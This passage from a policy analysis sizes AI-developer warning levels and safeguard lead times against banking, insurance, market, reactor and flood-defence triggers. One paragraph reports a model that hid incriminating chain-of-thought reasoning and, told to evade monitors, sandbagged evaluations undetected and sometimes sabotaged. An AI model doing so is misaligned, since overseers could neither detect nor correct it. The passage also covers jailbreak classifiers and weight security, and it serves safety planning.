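The safeguards were also unfinished when Anthropic activated the standard. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic described one of its main security controls as preliminary. On 14 May 2025, the month of activation, it amended the standard to exclude theft by all sophisticated insiders, having previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that staff had disagreed about the goal, and that some thought the standard should stop even technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available.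 A developer can meet a deadline by lowering the requirements for a safeguard, so a lead time means little unless the developer has first written down what the finished safeguard must do.

Once the classifiers exist, fixing them is much quicker. When someone finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic uses a model to generate many similar attacks and trains a classifier to block them. It aims to do this in days to weeks. A developer whose next safeguard is an improved classifier can therefore use a much later trigger than a developer with no classifier.

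### Securing model weights

The usual scale for weight security comes from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, in the RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, defined by the attackers that a developer could probably keep out:

- **SL1:** amateurs
- **SL2:** professionals looking for easy targets
- **SL3:** criminal syndicates and insiders
- **SL4:** the ordinary operations of leading state cyber agencies
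- **SL5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable states

The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4.

Some of the work is ordinary software engineering. For ASL-3, Anthropic introduced more than 100 controls, including a rule that a second person must approve any employee's access to the model weights. It also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. Weights are large files, so a slow connection gives defenders time to notice a theft. At one megabyte a second, for example, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy a terabyte.

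SL5 involves buildings and hardware as well as software. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* focuses on what developers must plan years in advance, such as building facilities, buying hardware and developing their own abilities. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach it. The version published by the think tank IFP calls for the White House to lead the coordination needed over two to three years.

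Karnofsky's estimate is similar but more pessimistic. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that within about two years their models would be capable enough to need protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to provide that protection so soon without pausing development or restricting deployment so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

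If SL5 took two years to implement, and testing and deciding took another four months, capability would double seven times in that period, and the warning level for a 32-hour limit would be 15 minutes. A developer with models near the limit would have needed to start years ago. Nevo and colleagues reached the same practical conclusion in 2024, when they wrote that sufficient security would require investments "starting today" if AI advanced rapidly over the following few years.

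Karnofsky questions whether weight security should be the top priority. He worries that Anthropic's focus on it, and on limiting outgoing data in particular, took effort away from many small improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. If he is right, a measure's long lead time is a reason to start it early only if the measure is worth having.

### Safeguards that nobody has invented

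Some capabilities may need a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary text, and rated it better behaved overall than its predecessor. But OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to check a model's alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

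Using the formula with a guess at how long such research will take doesn't help. Suppose a developer guesses two years, with a typical deviation of two years, and wants a 95 per cent chance of being in time. With the other values from the worked example, the warning level is about 17 doublings below the limit. If the limit is a 32-hour task, the warning level is a task that takes a skilled person less than a second.

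A developer can't use a trigger that low to decide when to start, because every useful model is already above it. The research needs to start now, and until it succeeds the developer has only the hard trigger to keep its models below the limit. Karnofsky saw how difficult this is when Anthropic tried to prepare for the level after ASL-3. Anthropic had to choose between long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort and gradual improvements that might never be enough, and the work no longer had its earlier urgency.

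### Lead times outside the laboratory

Developers can't provide every safeguard themselves. While OpenAI was testing Astra's ability to attack V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, the model found and used two unreported flaws. OpenAI could tell the maintainers, but the maintainers had to write the fixes and users had to install them. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days for a fix before publishing the flaw, and many machines stay unpatched long after that. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after its first warning about the model.

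Biological defences can take longer still. The first covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months to go from publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, even with emergency funding and years of earlier research to build on. Stockpiling protective equipment and building systems to detect new pathogens also take time, and a developer can't order any of this. It can only warn governments, vaccine makers and others about its test results early enough for them to act.

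How early work on safeguards needs to start depends partly on how quickly a dangerous capability spreads. Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET, calls the time before it becomes widely available an adaptation buffer. When a frontier model first gains the capability, only a few companies can offer it. Costs then fall, competitors catch up, and eventually someone publishes a model with the capability for anyone to download. Toner argues that society can't prevent this spread indefinitely and should use the buffer to prepare.

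The buffer seems to be short. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best models by about four months. That is just long enough for a 90-day software fix, with a month left for people to install it, but not for a vaccine that takes eleven months. Work on the vaccine would have to begin seven months before a frontier model reached the dangerous level. In the worked example, that puts the warning level for outside defences at 9.5 hours, or lower once testing and decision time are included.

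Four months is also an estimate for models in general, and open models could be further behind or closer in a particular skill such as virology.

Misuse classifiers can be worth building even if they take longer to build than open models take to catch up. If a developer spends seven months building them and an equally capable open model comes out four months after its own, attackers can switch to the open model. But the developer can reuse most of the system on its next model, which will again be ahead of the open ones. Classifiers on each new model give others time to prepare before open models catch up. If a leading developer published its weights at launch, others would lose that time.

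## Warning and intervention levels in banking, insurance and markets

Financial regulators have used tiered triggers for more than thirty years, and several crises have shown where those triggers fail. Most of these triggers are based on capital, which is roughly what a firm owns minus what it owes. Losses reduce a bank's or insurer's capital, and a firm with none left is insolvent. Regulators therefore act as capital falls towards a limit, whereas an AI developer acts as capabilities rise towards one. The safety buffer in finance is the capital a firm still has above the limit.

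American regulators mostly set warning and intervention levels at conventional round numbers. European insurance law bases them on a probability of insolvency, and two sets of guidance for banks base them on how long a response takes.

### The American ladder for banks

Congress introduced prompt corrective action, the American system for intervening in banks, in December 1991. The law, in the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* title, defines five categories of bank and attaches consequences to each, but it lets regulators set most of the levels that separate them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency sets the levels for national banks in its rule *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013).

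The rule measures capital in several ways. The leverage ratio compares a bank's core capital with its total assets. The risk-based ratios count risky assets, such as business loans, more heavily than safe ones, such as government bonds. A bank has to meet every minimum, so its weakest ratio decides its category. Two of the ratios work as follows:

| Category | Total risk-based ratio | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
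|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Few restrictions |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Plan to restore capital within 45 days; limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulator must impose at least one stronger measure |
| Critically undercapitalised | No separate level | Tangible equity, a similar measure, at 2% of assets or less | Receiver within 90 days, or a documented alternative |

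The regulator normally has 60 days to accept or reject an undercapitalised bank's plan. Until it accepts one, the bank generally may not let its average assets grow from one quarter to the next, buy other companies, open branches or start new lines of business. A bank that fails to produce an acceptable plan on time, or to carry it out, is treated as significantly undercapitalised, even if its capital hasn't fallen any further. The regulator can then make it sell shares, merge, shrink or dismiss its managers.

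A receiver takes over a failing bank and sells it or winds it up. Congress did not let regulators set the critical capital level below 2 per cent of assets, so a receiver should take over while the bank still has some capital on its books.

The law doesn't tie any of these levels to the time a rescue takes, but one can work out how much time they allow. Banks report their capital every quarter, about a month after the quarter ends. If a bank becomes undercapitalised just after the end of a quarter, the worst case is:

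```
next quarter's end, then the report     about 4 months
bank writes its plan                    1.5 months
regulator reviews the plan              2 months
total                                   about 7.5 months
```

A bank whose leverage ratio has just dropped below 4 per cent can lose about 2 per cent of its assets before it becomes critically undercapitalised. It has time to get a plan approved only if it loses less than about 0.27 per cent of its assets a month. Under the OCC rule, a bank must tell the regulator within 15 days of any material event that would put it in a lower category. If the bank recognises its losses promptly, this notice could cut the time needed to get a plan approved to four months, so the bank could lose assets almost twice as fast and still have a plan approved in time.

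### Four levels for American insurers

State insurance regulators have a similar ladder. Their national association, the NAIC, adopted a model law in 1993, and most states have passed something close to it. Each insurer uses a formula to calculate how much capital it needs for its size and risks. The regulator compares the insurer's actual capital with a benchmark from this formula, called the authorised control level.

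The NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital (RBC) for Insurers Model Act* (2012) has four action levels. The Infinite Actuary, a company that prepares actuaries for their exams, gives the usual percentages:

| Capital as a share of the benchmark | Level | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 150% to 200% | Company action | The insurer submits a corrective plan within 45 days |
| 100% to 150% | Regulatory action | The insurer submits a plan; the regulator examines it and orders corrections |
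| 70% to 100% | Authorised control | The regulator may take control |
| Below 70% | Mandatory control | The regulator must take control, but may wait up to 90 days if it expects a recovery |

The first two levels work like early-warning levels, and the last is a hard trigger. Between 70 and 100 per cent, the regulator has the legal power to act but doesn't have to use it. This is useful because taking over an insurer normally invites a legal challenge, and with this power the regulator doesn't first have to prove that the company is insolvent. NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital* describes the thresholds as one of the tools that give regulators this authority, and warns against using them alone to judge whether an insurer is sound.

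One reason for the warning is that insurers report these figures only once a year, by 1 March. If an insurer fell below a level in early January, the annual report could take almost 14 months to show it, although regulators would often learn of the trouble sooner from other filings.

Some state laws also set an earlier trigger for insurers whose capital is falling. Under Nebraska's law, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a life insurer normally reaches the company action level when its capital falls to twice the benchmark, but at three times the benchmark if its capital is on a negative trend. This is a crude version of the sizing rule, since a firm approaching the limit has to act while it is further away. The law has only two settings, so an insurer losing capital very quickly gets the same trigger as one losing it slowly.

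### Solvency II and the probability of ruin

The European Union's Solvency II directive sets two capital requirements for insurers. The Solvency Capital Requirement is enough capital to absorb a year's losses in 99.5 per cent of cases. The Minimum Capital Requirement is the lower level, below which policyholders would face an unacceptable risk if the insurer kept operating. According to *Calculation of the Minimum Capital Requirement*, an article of the directive published by the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, the minimum should cover a year's losses in 85 per cent of cases and must be between 25 and 45 per cent of the Solvency Capital Requirement.

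The deadlines are in EIOPA's *Non-Compliance with the Solvency Capital Requirement* and EIOPA's *Non-Compliance with the Minimum Capital Requirement*:

| Step | Solvency Capital Requirement | Minimum Capital Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the supervisor | Immediately | Immediately |
| Submit a recovery plan | Within 2 months | Within 1 month |
| Restore the capital | Within 6 months, or 9 if the supervisor agrees | Within 3 months |

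An insurer must also tell its supervisor if it is at risk of breaching either requirement in the next three months. This adds an early-warning level that depends on a forecast instead of a fixed amount of capital. If the insurer misses the three-month deadline for restoring its capital to the minimum, it loses its authorisation to do business.

The directive gets its capital levels from probabilities and sets its deadlines separately, but a rough calculation suggests that an insurer at either level would probably have its full recovery period before it reached the next one. The calculation assumes that an insurer's gains and losses are normally distributed, average zero and are independent from month to month, so their typical total grows with the square root of time. An insurer exactly at the Solvency Capital Requirement, with a minimum at 45 per cent of it, has about a 2 per cent chance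 of being below the minimum after six months. An insurer exactly at the minimum has a 15 per cent chance of having lost all its capital after a year, but only about a 2 per cent chance after three months.

These assumptions are favourable, because an insurer that has just breached a requirement is probably having a bad year, and the next few months may be bad for the same reason. But the calculation shows how to convert a level based on a probability of loss into an amount of time, if we know how widely losses vary. It also shows why the lower requirement needs a shorter deadline.

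### Basel's year of notice

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which agrees international standards for banks, introduced a countercyclical capital buffer with lead time built into its design. Banks build up this extra capital while lending in a country is growing dangerously fast, and can use it to absorb losses when the boom ends. Under the committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), authorities announce any increase up to 12 months in advance, because banks need time to raise the money, while reductions take effect immediately.

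The main indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap. To calculate it, an authority divides the total debt of households and businesses by the country's annual output (GDP), expresses the result as a percentage and subtracts its long-term trend. The suggested buffer, as a percentage of banks' risk-weighted assets, then depends on two thresholds:

```
gap below 2 points:       buffer = 0
gap from 2 to 10 points:  buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8
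gap above 10 points:      buffer = 2.5
```

If debt is 6 points above its trend, for example, the buffer is 1.25 per cent.

The lower threshold depends partly on how long banks need to raise capital. They get a year, so the gap should pass 2 points at least two to three years before a crisis. Authorities review the buffer every quarter, so waiting for a review and then giving a year's notice can take 15 months. That leaves 9 to 21 months for authorities to confirm the signal and raise the buffer in stages. The threshold also has to be high enough that banks don't need extra capital in normal times. The committee checked both thresholds against past banking crises.

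An indicator that gives years of warning has to start moving early and keep moving in the same direction. The Basel Committee compared several candidates:

- **The credit-to-GDP gap** tended to rise smoothly before the most serious crises.
- **Property and share prices** also rose, but fell back towards their trends long before the trouble began, so authorities relying on them would have released the buffer too soon.
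- **Bank losses** were low in ordinary good years as well as dangerous booms, so they couldn't distinguish between the two.
- **Credit spreads**, the extra interest that companies pay to borrow, gave a good signal before 2008. In earlier American data, they made the 2001 recession look worse than the banking troubles of the late 1980s and early 1990s.

The credit-to-GDP gap also has faults. It rises when GDP falls, even if nobody is borrowing more, and its statistical trend captures turning points poorly. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many of the criticisms but defends the gap as a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. The committee never intended authorities to follow the gap mechanically. In a passage quoted in *Crisis Aftermath*, it explained that a strict rule would require confidence that the variables would never "send out false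 signals", which nobody could have.

Basel's approach is close to the sizing rule, but it starts with a required warning time and looks for a threshold that would have given that much warning before past crises. It doesn't need an estimate of how fast the gap will grow, because the past crises already reflect that. But it does need enough past crises to test the threshold on, and future crises have to resemble them.

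### European recovery plans

The European Banking Authority (EBA) applies the same reasoning to individual banks. Every EU bank has to prepare a recovery plan, which lists what it could do if it got into serious trouble, such as selling a subsidiary or issuing new shares. The bank also chooses indicators that its managers use to decide when to consider these options. These indicators must cover capital, liquidity (the cash and easily sold assets available to meet withdrawals), profitability and asset quality, and normally also market prices and the wider economy.

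Under the EBA's *Guidelines on recovery plan indicators under Article 9 of Directive 2014/59/EU* (2021), a bank should set its thresholds further from danger if its recovery options are complex or slow. It has to allow time for internal decisions, regulatory approvals in each country and practical obstacles. It should also consider how quickly its position could deteriorate, and leave more room if it depends on a narrow range of business. These are the main terms of the sizing rule, although the guidelines contain no formula. The bank has to explain its choice and show its supervisor that it would cross the thresholds early enough to act.

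Suppose a hypothetical bank's best option is to sell a subsidiary, which would take nine months including approvals. If its capital ratio could fall by 0.2 percentage points a month in a crisis, its trigger should be at least 1.8 points above its minimum. If it could issue shares in three months instead, 0.6 points would be enough.

The guidelines also account for something the formula ignores, which is that some recovery options become slower or stop working as a crisis gets worse. A bank can often raise capital from investors while it is only slightly weak, but may find no buyers once it is close to breaching its legal requirements. Its lead time therefore depends on where it sets the trigger. In the example, an option that takes three months at 2 points above the requirement might take nine months at 0.6 points, so a trigger based on the three-month figure would be far too late. Anthropic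 had a milder version of this problem when it found that testing took longer as its models neared a threshold.

The EBA also requires progressive warnings, like a traffic light, to alert managers that a measure may soon reach its threshold. Where it's hard to name a single level that calls for action, the EBA suggests watching how fast the measure is changing.

The EBA added this advice because its 2015 guidelines had produced disappointing results. Many banks crossed their indicators too late, and many had set the thresholds too close to the regulatory requirements to give much warning. Banks have some reason to set them close, because a trigger well above the requirement is breached more often and managers have to explain each breach to the supervisor. If a firm is told to allow for lead time, someone therefore also needs to check its estimate.

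### When capital figures fall too late

The American ladder faced its first severe test after 2008, when hundreds of banks failed. A 2011 review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that most banks that entered the ladder for lack of capital between 2006 and 2010 had not recovered by the end of that period. Banks that failed after going through the process cost the deposit insurance fund about as much, relative to their assets, as failed banks that had never been through it.

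This is strong evidence against the early stages of the ladder, since the law's stated purpose is to resolve failing banks at the lowest long-term cost to the fund. The ladder may still have had some effect, because banks that failed without entering it may have differed in other ways. Regulators told the GAO that the ladder had helped them close banks in an orderly way and had encouraged other banks to raise capital.

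The main difficulty was that capital lags behind a bank's real condition. A bank can make bad loans for years and report good profits until borrowers stop paying. It records the losses only then, when it may be too late to find new investors. Examiners had often noticed weak management or risky concentrations of lending well before the capital ratios fell. The GAO recommended that regulators consider other triggers, including some that would require earlier action.

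Raising the capital ratio that triggers intervention would only partly solve this. If a bank's reported ratio stays at 11 per cent until six months before it fails, moving the trigger from 8 to 9 per cent adds little time. The second premise of the sizing calculation fails here, because the regulator cannot measure how close the bank is to the limit. An indicator that moves earlier would help more than a larger buffer on the capital ratio.

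Silicon Valley Bank showed how large the error could be. At the end of 2022 it was well capitalised, the highest category on the ladder. It had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and their value dropped as rates rose. The bank planned to hold most of them to maturity, so accounting rules let it leave the losses on those bonds out of its capital. Those losses came to about $15 billion, almost as much as its entire capital.

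On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Many of its depositors were technology companies that talked to one another and had balances far above the insured limit. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for about $100 billion more by the time regulators closed the bank on 10 March. The bank went directly from the top category to receivership.

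A capital trigger that relied on a 45-day plan could not have allowed for a run this fast. Even the EBA's faster procedure gives a bank one business day to alert its managers to a crossed threshold and another to notify its supervisor, which is about as long as the run lasted. Regulators would have had to act on the falling value of the bonds and the bank's dependence on large uninsured deposits, which made a run likely and had been visible for months.

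The law did allow for judgement, because a regulator that finds a bank in an unsafe condition can treat it as one category lower, whatever its capital. But this only moves a well-capitalised bank to adequately capitalised, a category with few restrictions. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the failed bank, could also have used its general powers. Its own 2023 review concluded that supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed.

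### Two levels too close together

Stock exchanges use automatic triggers too. A circuit breaker halts trading after prices fall by a set amount, which gives investors time to check the news and decide whether they still want to sell. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent, unless the fall comes late in the day. At 20 per cent they close until the next day.

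China introduced its own circuit breaker in January 2016, with a 15-minute halt at 5 per cent and closure for the day at 7 per cent. On 4 January, the first trading day under the new rules, the main index reached the 5 per cent level in the early afternoon, and the 7 per cent level about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, the index reached both levels within half an hour of the opening, the second within about two minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the system that evening, after four days of trading.

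The 15-minute halt needed no buffer, because prices cannot fall while trading is stopped. The 2-point gap between the levels had to cover the period after trading resumed when buyers might return. Chinese share prices often moved by several per cent in a day, so a 5 per cent fall could easily reach 7 per cent.

The second level may also have made the fall faster. An investor who expects the market to close at 7 per cent has a reason to sell at 5 or 6, while it is still possible. If enough investors do this, their selling pushes the market down to the level that closes it, which economists call the magnet effect. Investors in January 2016 were also selling because they were worried about the economy and a weakening currency, but the narrow gap between the two levels made the incentive to sell early much stronger.

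American exchanges used their 7 per cent halt four times in March 2020, at the start of the covid-19 pandemic. The index's fall never reached 13 per cent, the level for the next halt, on any of those days. The wider spacing gave buyers more room to return before the next halt, but it was not the only reason, because governments and central banks were also trying to calm the markets.

The magnet effect matters for any trigger that people can anticipate. The sizing rule treats the growth rate as independent of where the levels are set, which is reasonable for a quantity that nobody is trying to move. But a developer that expected to have to stop releases at a hard trigger might rush a model out just before reaching it, and the buffer would have to allow for that.

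### Forbearance and the case for judgement

American bank triggers are partly automatic because regulators with more discretion delayed acting on insolvent lenders in the 1980s. When interest rates rose at the end of the 1970s, savings and loan associations had to pay much more to keep their depositors, while still earning low fixed rates on long-term mortgages. By the early 1980s, many were insolvent if their mortgages were valued at market prices. Regulators lowered capital requirements, loosened accounting rules and let many insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover.

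This is forbearance. It can tempt a regulator because closing a lender causes immediate losses and complaints and may prove unnecessary, while waiting does no harm at first. But the owners of an insolvent lender have nothing left to lose, so they can take large risks with insured deposits and keep any profits. Some of the savings and loans did this and made their losses much worse. The clean-up cost about $150 billion, most of it from taxpayers.

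Congress wrote the 1991 law to make waiting harder. It did not remove the choice altogether, but attached conditions that grow stricter with time:

1. Within 90 days of a bank becoming critically undercapitalised, its regulator must appoint a receiver or do something else that would better serve the law's purpose.
2. If the regulator chooses something else, it must record its reasons and get the agreement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund.
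3. That decision expires after 90 days. The regulator must then appoint a receiver or make a new decision with the FDIC's agreement.
4. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average in the calendar quarter that starts 270 days after it first reached that level, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a solvent, improving bank that the heads of both agencies certify as viable.

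Under the U.S. Code, if a bank's failure costs the fund more than $50 million, the agency's inspector general must also investigate why and assess how the agency supervised the bank. Anyone can request the report. An official who lets a bank keep operating therefore knows that someone may later ask why.

One argument for allowing judgement is that a breach can be a false alarm. The EBA points out that a breach may not mean that a bank's position has deteriorated. Its guidelines therefore require the bank to consider acting, but let it do nothing if it can give its supervisor a clear explanation. A false alarm does little harm if managers only have to discuss it, but closing a healthy bank because of one would be a serious mistake.

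Automatic action can also make a general crisis worse. If many insurers breach their requirements at once and sell the same assets to recover, prices fall further and more insurers get into trouble. To limit this, Solvency II lets supervisors extend the six-month recovery period by up to seven years when EIOPA declares an exceptional situation. EIOPA can do so if a market crash, a major catastrophe or a long period of low interest rates affects insurers with a significant share of the market. Insurers given an extension must report their progress every three months and lose the extension if they make no significant progress.

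Seven years is a very long time for an exception to a six-month deadline. The quarterly reports make it less like the forbearance of the 1980s, because a firm that does nothing eventually loses the extension. It is harder to know whether supervisors would withdraw it during a crisis. The EBA took a firmer line after authorities temporarily relaxed some requirements during covid-19. It does not allow banks to lower their recovery triggers automatically to match such relief, since timely warnings matter most during a crisis.

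Judgement is more valuable for acting before a trigger than for delaying after one. Examiners knew about the problems at many failing banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, while the capital figures still looked healthy. They needed the power to act early on evidence those figures left out, and some pressure to use it. After a trigger, the person deciding usually has a reason to wait, so automatic action with a narrow exception is safer. American bank law has parts of both approaches, but most of its pressure to act comes in the last stage, when the bank has very little capital left.

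The same arrangement could work for a capability tripwire. A developer would be free to act early on any worrying evidence, but once a model crossed a hard trigger, the developer would have to stop unless it recorded its reasons for continuing, and that permission would expire after a fixed time. A developer could adopt those conditions by itself. The FDIC's role is harder to copy, because a second approver inside the same company would also lose money when the model stops.

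## Trigger levels in reactors, flood defence and epidemics

American bank regulators mostly chose round numbers for their triggers and attached deadlines afterwards. Nuclear engineers, London's flood planners and the scientists who designed a covid-19 alert system for Austin, Texas, included response time when they calculated theirs. A reactor can shut down in seconds. Austin's strictest restrictions took about three weeks to reduce demand for intensive care, and a new barrier across the Thames may take 30 years.

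### From a reactor's safety limit to its trip setpoint

A reactor trips, or shuts down automatically, when a reading such as pressure reaches a preset value, the trip setpoint. American regulations require the operator to set this value so that the shutdown will correct the problem before the plant exceeds a safety limit. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses the method in the industry standard ISA-67.04.01, but operators may use another if they can justify it.

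The method works down from the safety limit in two steps. Safety analysts first find the latest point at which a shutdown can begin and still keep the plant below the safety limit. They call this point the analytical limit, and the gap between the two limits covers the time the shutdown takes to work. Instrument engineers then subtract an allowance for measurement error from the analytical limit.

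Suppose a reactor's pressure must stay below 180 bar, and the fastest accident the analysts consider raises it by 2 bar a second. The sensor, the electronics and the control rods together take 3 seconds to stop the rise. Pressure climbs by 6 bar in that time, so the analytical limit is 174 bar. These figures are invented, and real analysts simulate the whole plant because pressure doesn't rise at a steady rate.

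Suppose the instrument's calibration could be off by 0.25 bar, the surrounding temperature could add an error of 0.5 bar, and the instrument could have drifted by 0.5 bar since its last calibration. If these errors are random and independent, engineers take the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.75 bar. They add any bias, an error that always goes the same way, in full. With a bias of 0.25 bar, the allowance is 1 bar and the highest safe setpoint is 173 bar. The plant might use 172 bar in case a technician sets the instrument slightly wrong.

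The standard requires each random allowance to cover the instrument's error with 95 per cent probability, and engineers must be 95 per cent confident that it does. They estimate the spread of errors from a limited sample, so they widen the allowance to reach that confidence. If they have too little data for that, they must choose a value that bounds the error and document their reasons.

The margin in the capability example uses only the first of these percentages because it treats the variability of growth and lead times as known. A developer that estimated this variability from a few models or projects would need a wider margin to be as confident as a nuclear engineer.

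### Drift and calibration

The regulator and the industry have disagreed about how to add up drift. A manufacturer might say that an instrument drifts by up to 0.25 per cent of its range every six months, while the plant recalibrates it every 24 months. If the instrument always drifts in the same direction, the total over the four periods could reach 1 per cent. If the drift in each period is independent, the square root of the sum of the squares gives 0.5 per cent.

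Engineers should lean towards the larger estimate when choosing a setpoint, so that the allowance isn't too small, but towards a smaller tolerance when checking an instrument's calibration, so that a faulty instrument doesn't pass. The capability example adds up variations in monthly growth as though they were independent, which gives the smaller figure. A developer with reason to think that fast months come in runs should use a larger allowance.

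At each check, technicians record the value at which the instrument would have tripped the reactor. If that value is outside a set band in either direction, they must find out whether the instrument is working properly before they return it to service. An instrument that would have tripped too early also fails the check, since it isn't behaving as the engineers predicted. A developer could apply the same rule to a model that scores far below its forecast, because the cause may be a fault in the test.

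Plant operators learned to do this partly from their mistakes. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that inadequate allowances for drift and changing conditions caused operational problems and may have let plants run outside their permitted values. When operators began to calculate setpoints formally, some found that technicians had been calibrating instruments to different values than the engineers had calculated.

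### Alarms before the trip

A trip is safe but expensive, so plants also have alarms that give operators a chance to prevent it. Refineries and chemical works do the same. An alarm is useful only if the operator has time to notice it, find the cause and act, and the action takes effect before the automatic system activates.

Suppose a faulty valve raises the pressure by 0.5 bar a minute and an operator needs ten minutes to correct it. The alarm must be at least 5 bar below the trip setpoint of 172 bar. Allowing another 2 bar for errors in both instruments puts it at 165 bar:

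| Level | Pressure | What the gap above it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | 180 bar | |
| Analytical limit | 174 bar | Pressure rise while the shutdown takes effect |
| Highest safe setpoint | 173 bar | Instrument errors |
| Trip setpoint | 172 bar | Errors in setting the instrument |
| Operator alarm | 165 bar | Pressure rise while the operator responds, and instrument errors |

Reactor engineers set the alarm level by measuring down from the trip setpoint rather than the safety limit, and a developer can set its early-warning level the same way, by measuring down from the hard trigger.

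In the fastest accident, pressure rises at 2 bar a second, going from 165 to 172 bar in 3.5 seconds, so no practical alarm level could give the operator ten minutes to respond. The trip setpoint therefore has to protect the reactor even if nobody responds to the alarm. Similarly, the buffer on a developer's hard trigger should be wide enough even if the early warning has led to no preparation.

Alarms set at lower levels give operators more time but also go off more often. During the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, so many alarms sounded that the operators struggled to pick out the important ones.

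### Deciding when to replace the Thames Barrier

The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates across the river in east London. It closes to protect the city from storm tides, which occur when a storm in the North Sea pushes water up the estuary. It is high enough to hold back a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance in any year, but a tide that rare will be higher as the sea rises.

According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the Barrier will probably stop giving this level of protection in 2070. Design and construction take many years, so the agency has to decide by 2040 whether to upgrade the Barrier or build a new one. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes the general method. Planners identify the conditions in which a defence will no longer be good enough, then count back by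 the time it takes to replace it to find the latest moment they can decide without a gap in protection.

The planners of the Thames project did this in terms of water levels as well as dates. They worked out how high the water would be when each upgrade became necessary, then used the lead time and the rate of rise to find the level at which to start. That level depends heavily on the rate. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of ten years of monitoring, gives two measured rates for Southend-on-Sea, at the mouth of the estuary. It also gives a projection of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, the highest of the main official scenarios, which averages 10.5 millimetres a year. Multiplying each rate by the lead time gives the buffer:

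| Rate of rise | Rise in 20 years | Rise in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 mm a year (measured, 1911–2018) | 3 cm | 4 cm |
| 3.6 mm a year (measured, 1990–2018) | 7 cm | 11 cm |
| 10.5 mm a year (average projection, 1990–2100) | 21 cm | 31 cm |

The agency sets its deadlines using the high projection for sea-level rise instead of the rate since 1990. If it relied on the recent rate, it could wait until the sea was 11 centimetres below the critical level before starting a barrier that takes 30 years to build. But if the sea then rose at the projected average, it would reach the critical level in about ten years, and the barrier would be 20 years late. The agency also tests the plan against more extreme possibilities. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) describes the original plan as based on a rise of 90 centimetres by 2100 but adaptable to as much as 2.7 metres.

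### How reviews move the decision

The agency reviews the estuary every five years and updates the plan every ten. It changes the dates for raising the defences but keeps the planned heights fixed. According to *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), for example, the walls downstream of the Barrier need raising when the 1-in-1,000 storm tide at Southend exceeds 5.24 metres above the national reference level.

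The first full update moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The monitoring review had predicted an earlier date because the projected rise was faster and the agency had raised its estimate of the current level of the highest regular tides.

The agency also moved the decision about the Barrier from 2050 to 2040 to allow enough time for planning and approval before construction. The new or upgraded barrier is still due in 2070, so the estimated lead time had in effect grown from 20 years to 30. For the walls downstream, the time allowed for planning alone rose from 5 years to between 10 and 15. An agency with long experience of building flood defences had therefore underestimated its lead times by a wide margin, and a developer planning safeguards that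 nobody has built before could make the same mistake.

Errors in the starting level can matter as much as errors in the rate. A tide gauge measures today's water accurately, but planners have to estimate a once-in-a-thousand-years storm tide statistically. If that estimate were 10 centimetres too low, the deadline would be about 28 years too late at the recent rate of rise, or about 10 years too late at the projected rate. The monitoring review found that the storm tides threatening the downstream walls had been overestimated. With the corrected estimate, the first deadline might have moved later despite the faster projected rise, but the agency kept it at 2040.

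### Choosing what to watch

The walls upstream hold back ordinary high tides, and the Barrier has to close whenever a tide might overtop them. Frequent closures leave less time for maintenance and make the Barrier less reliable, so the agency wants to keep the average below 50 a year.

The number of closures would be a poor trigger. It exceeded 10 in only three years between 1982 and 2020, but reached 50 in one of them, 2013–14. Weather and long tidal cycles cause most of this variation. By 2021 the agency had found no statistically significant increase in closures, although sea level rise had clearly accelerated over the same period.

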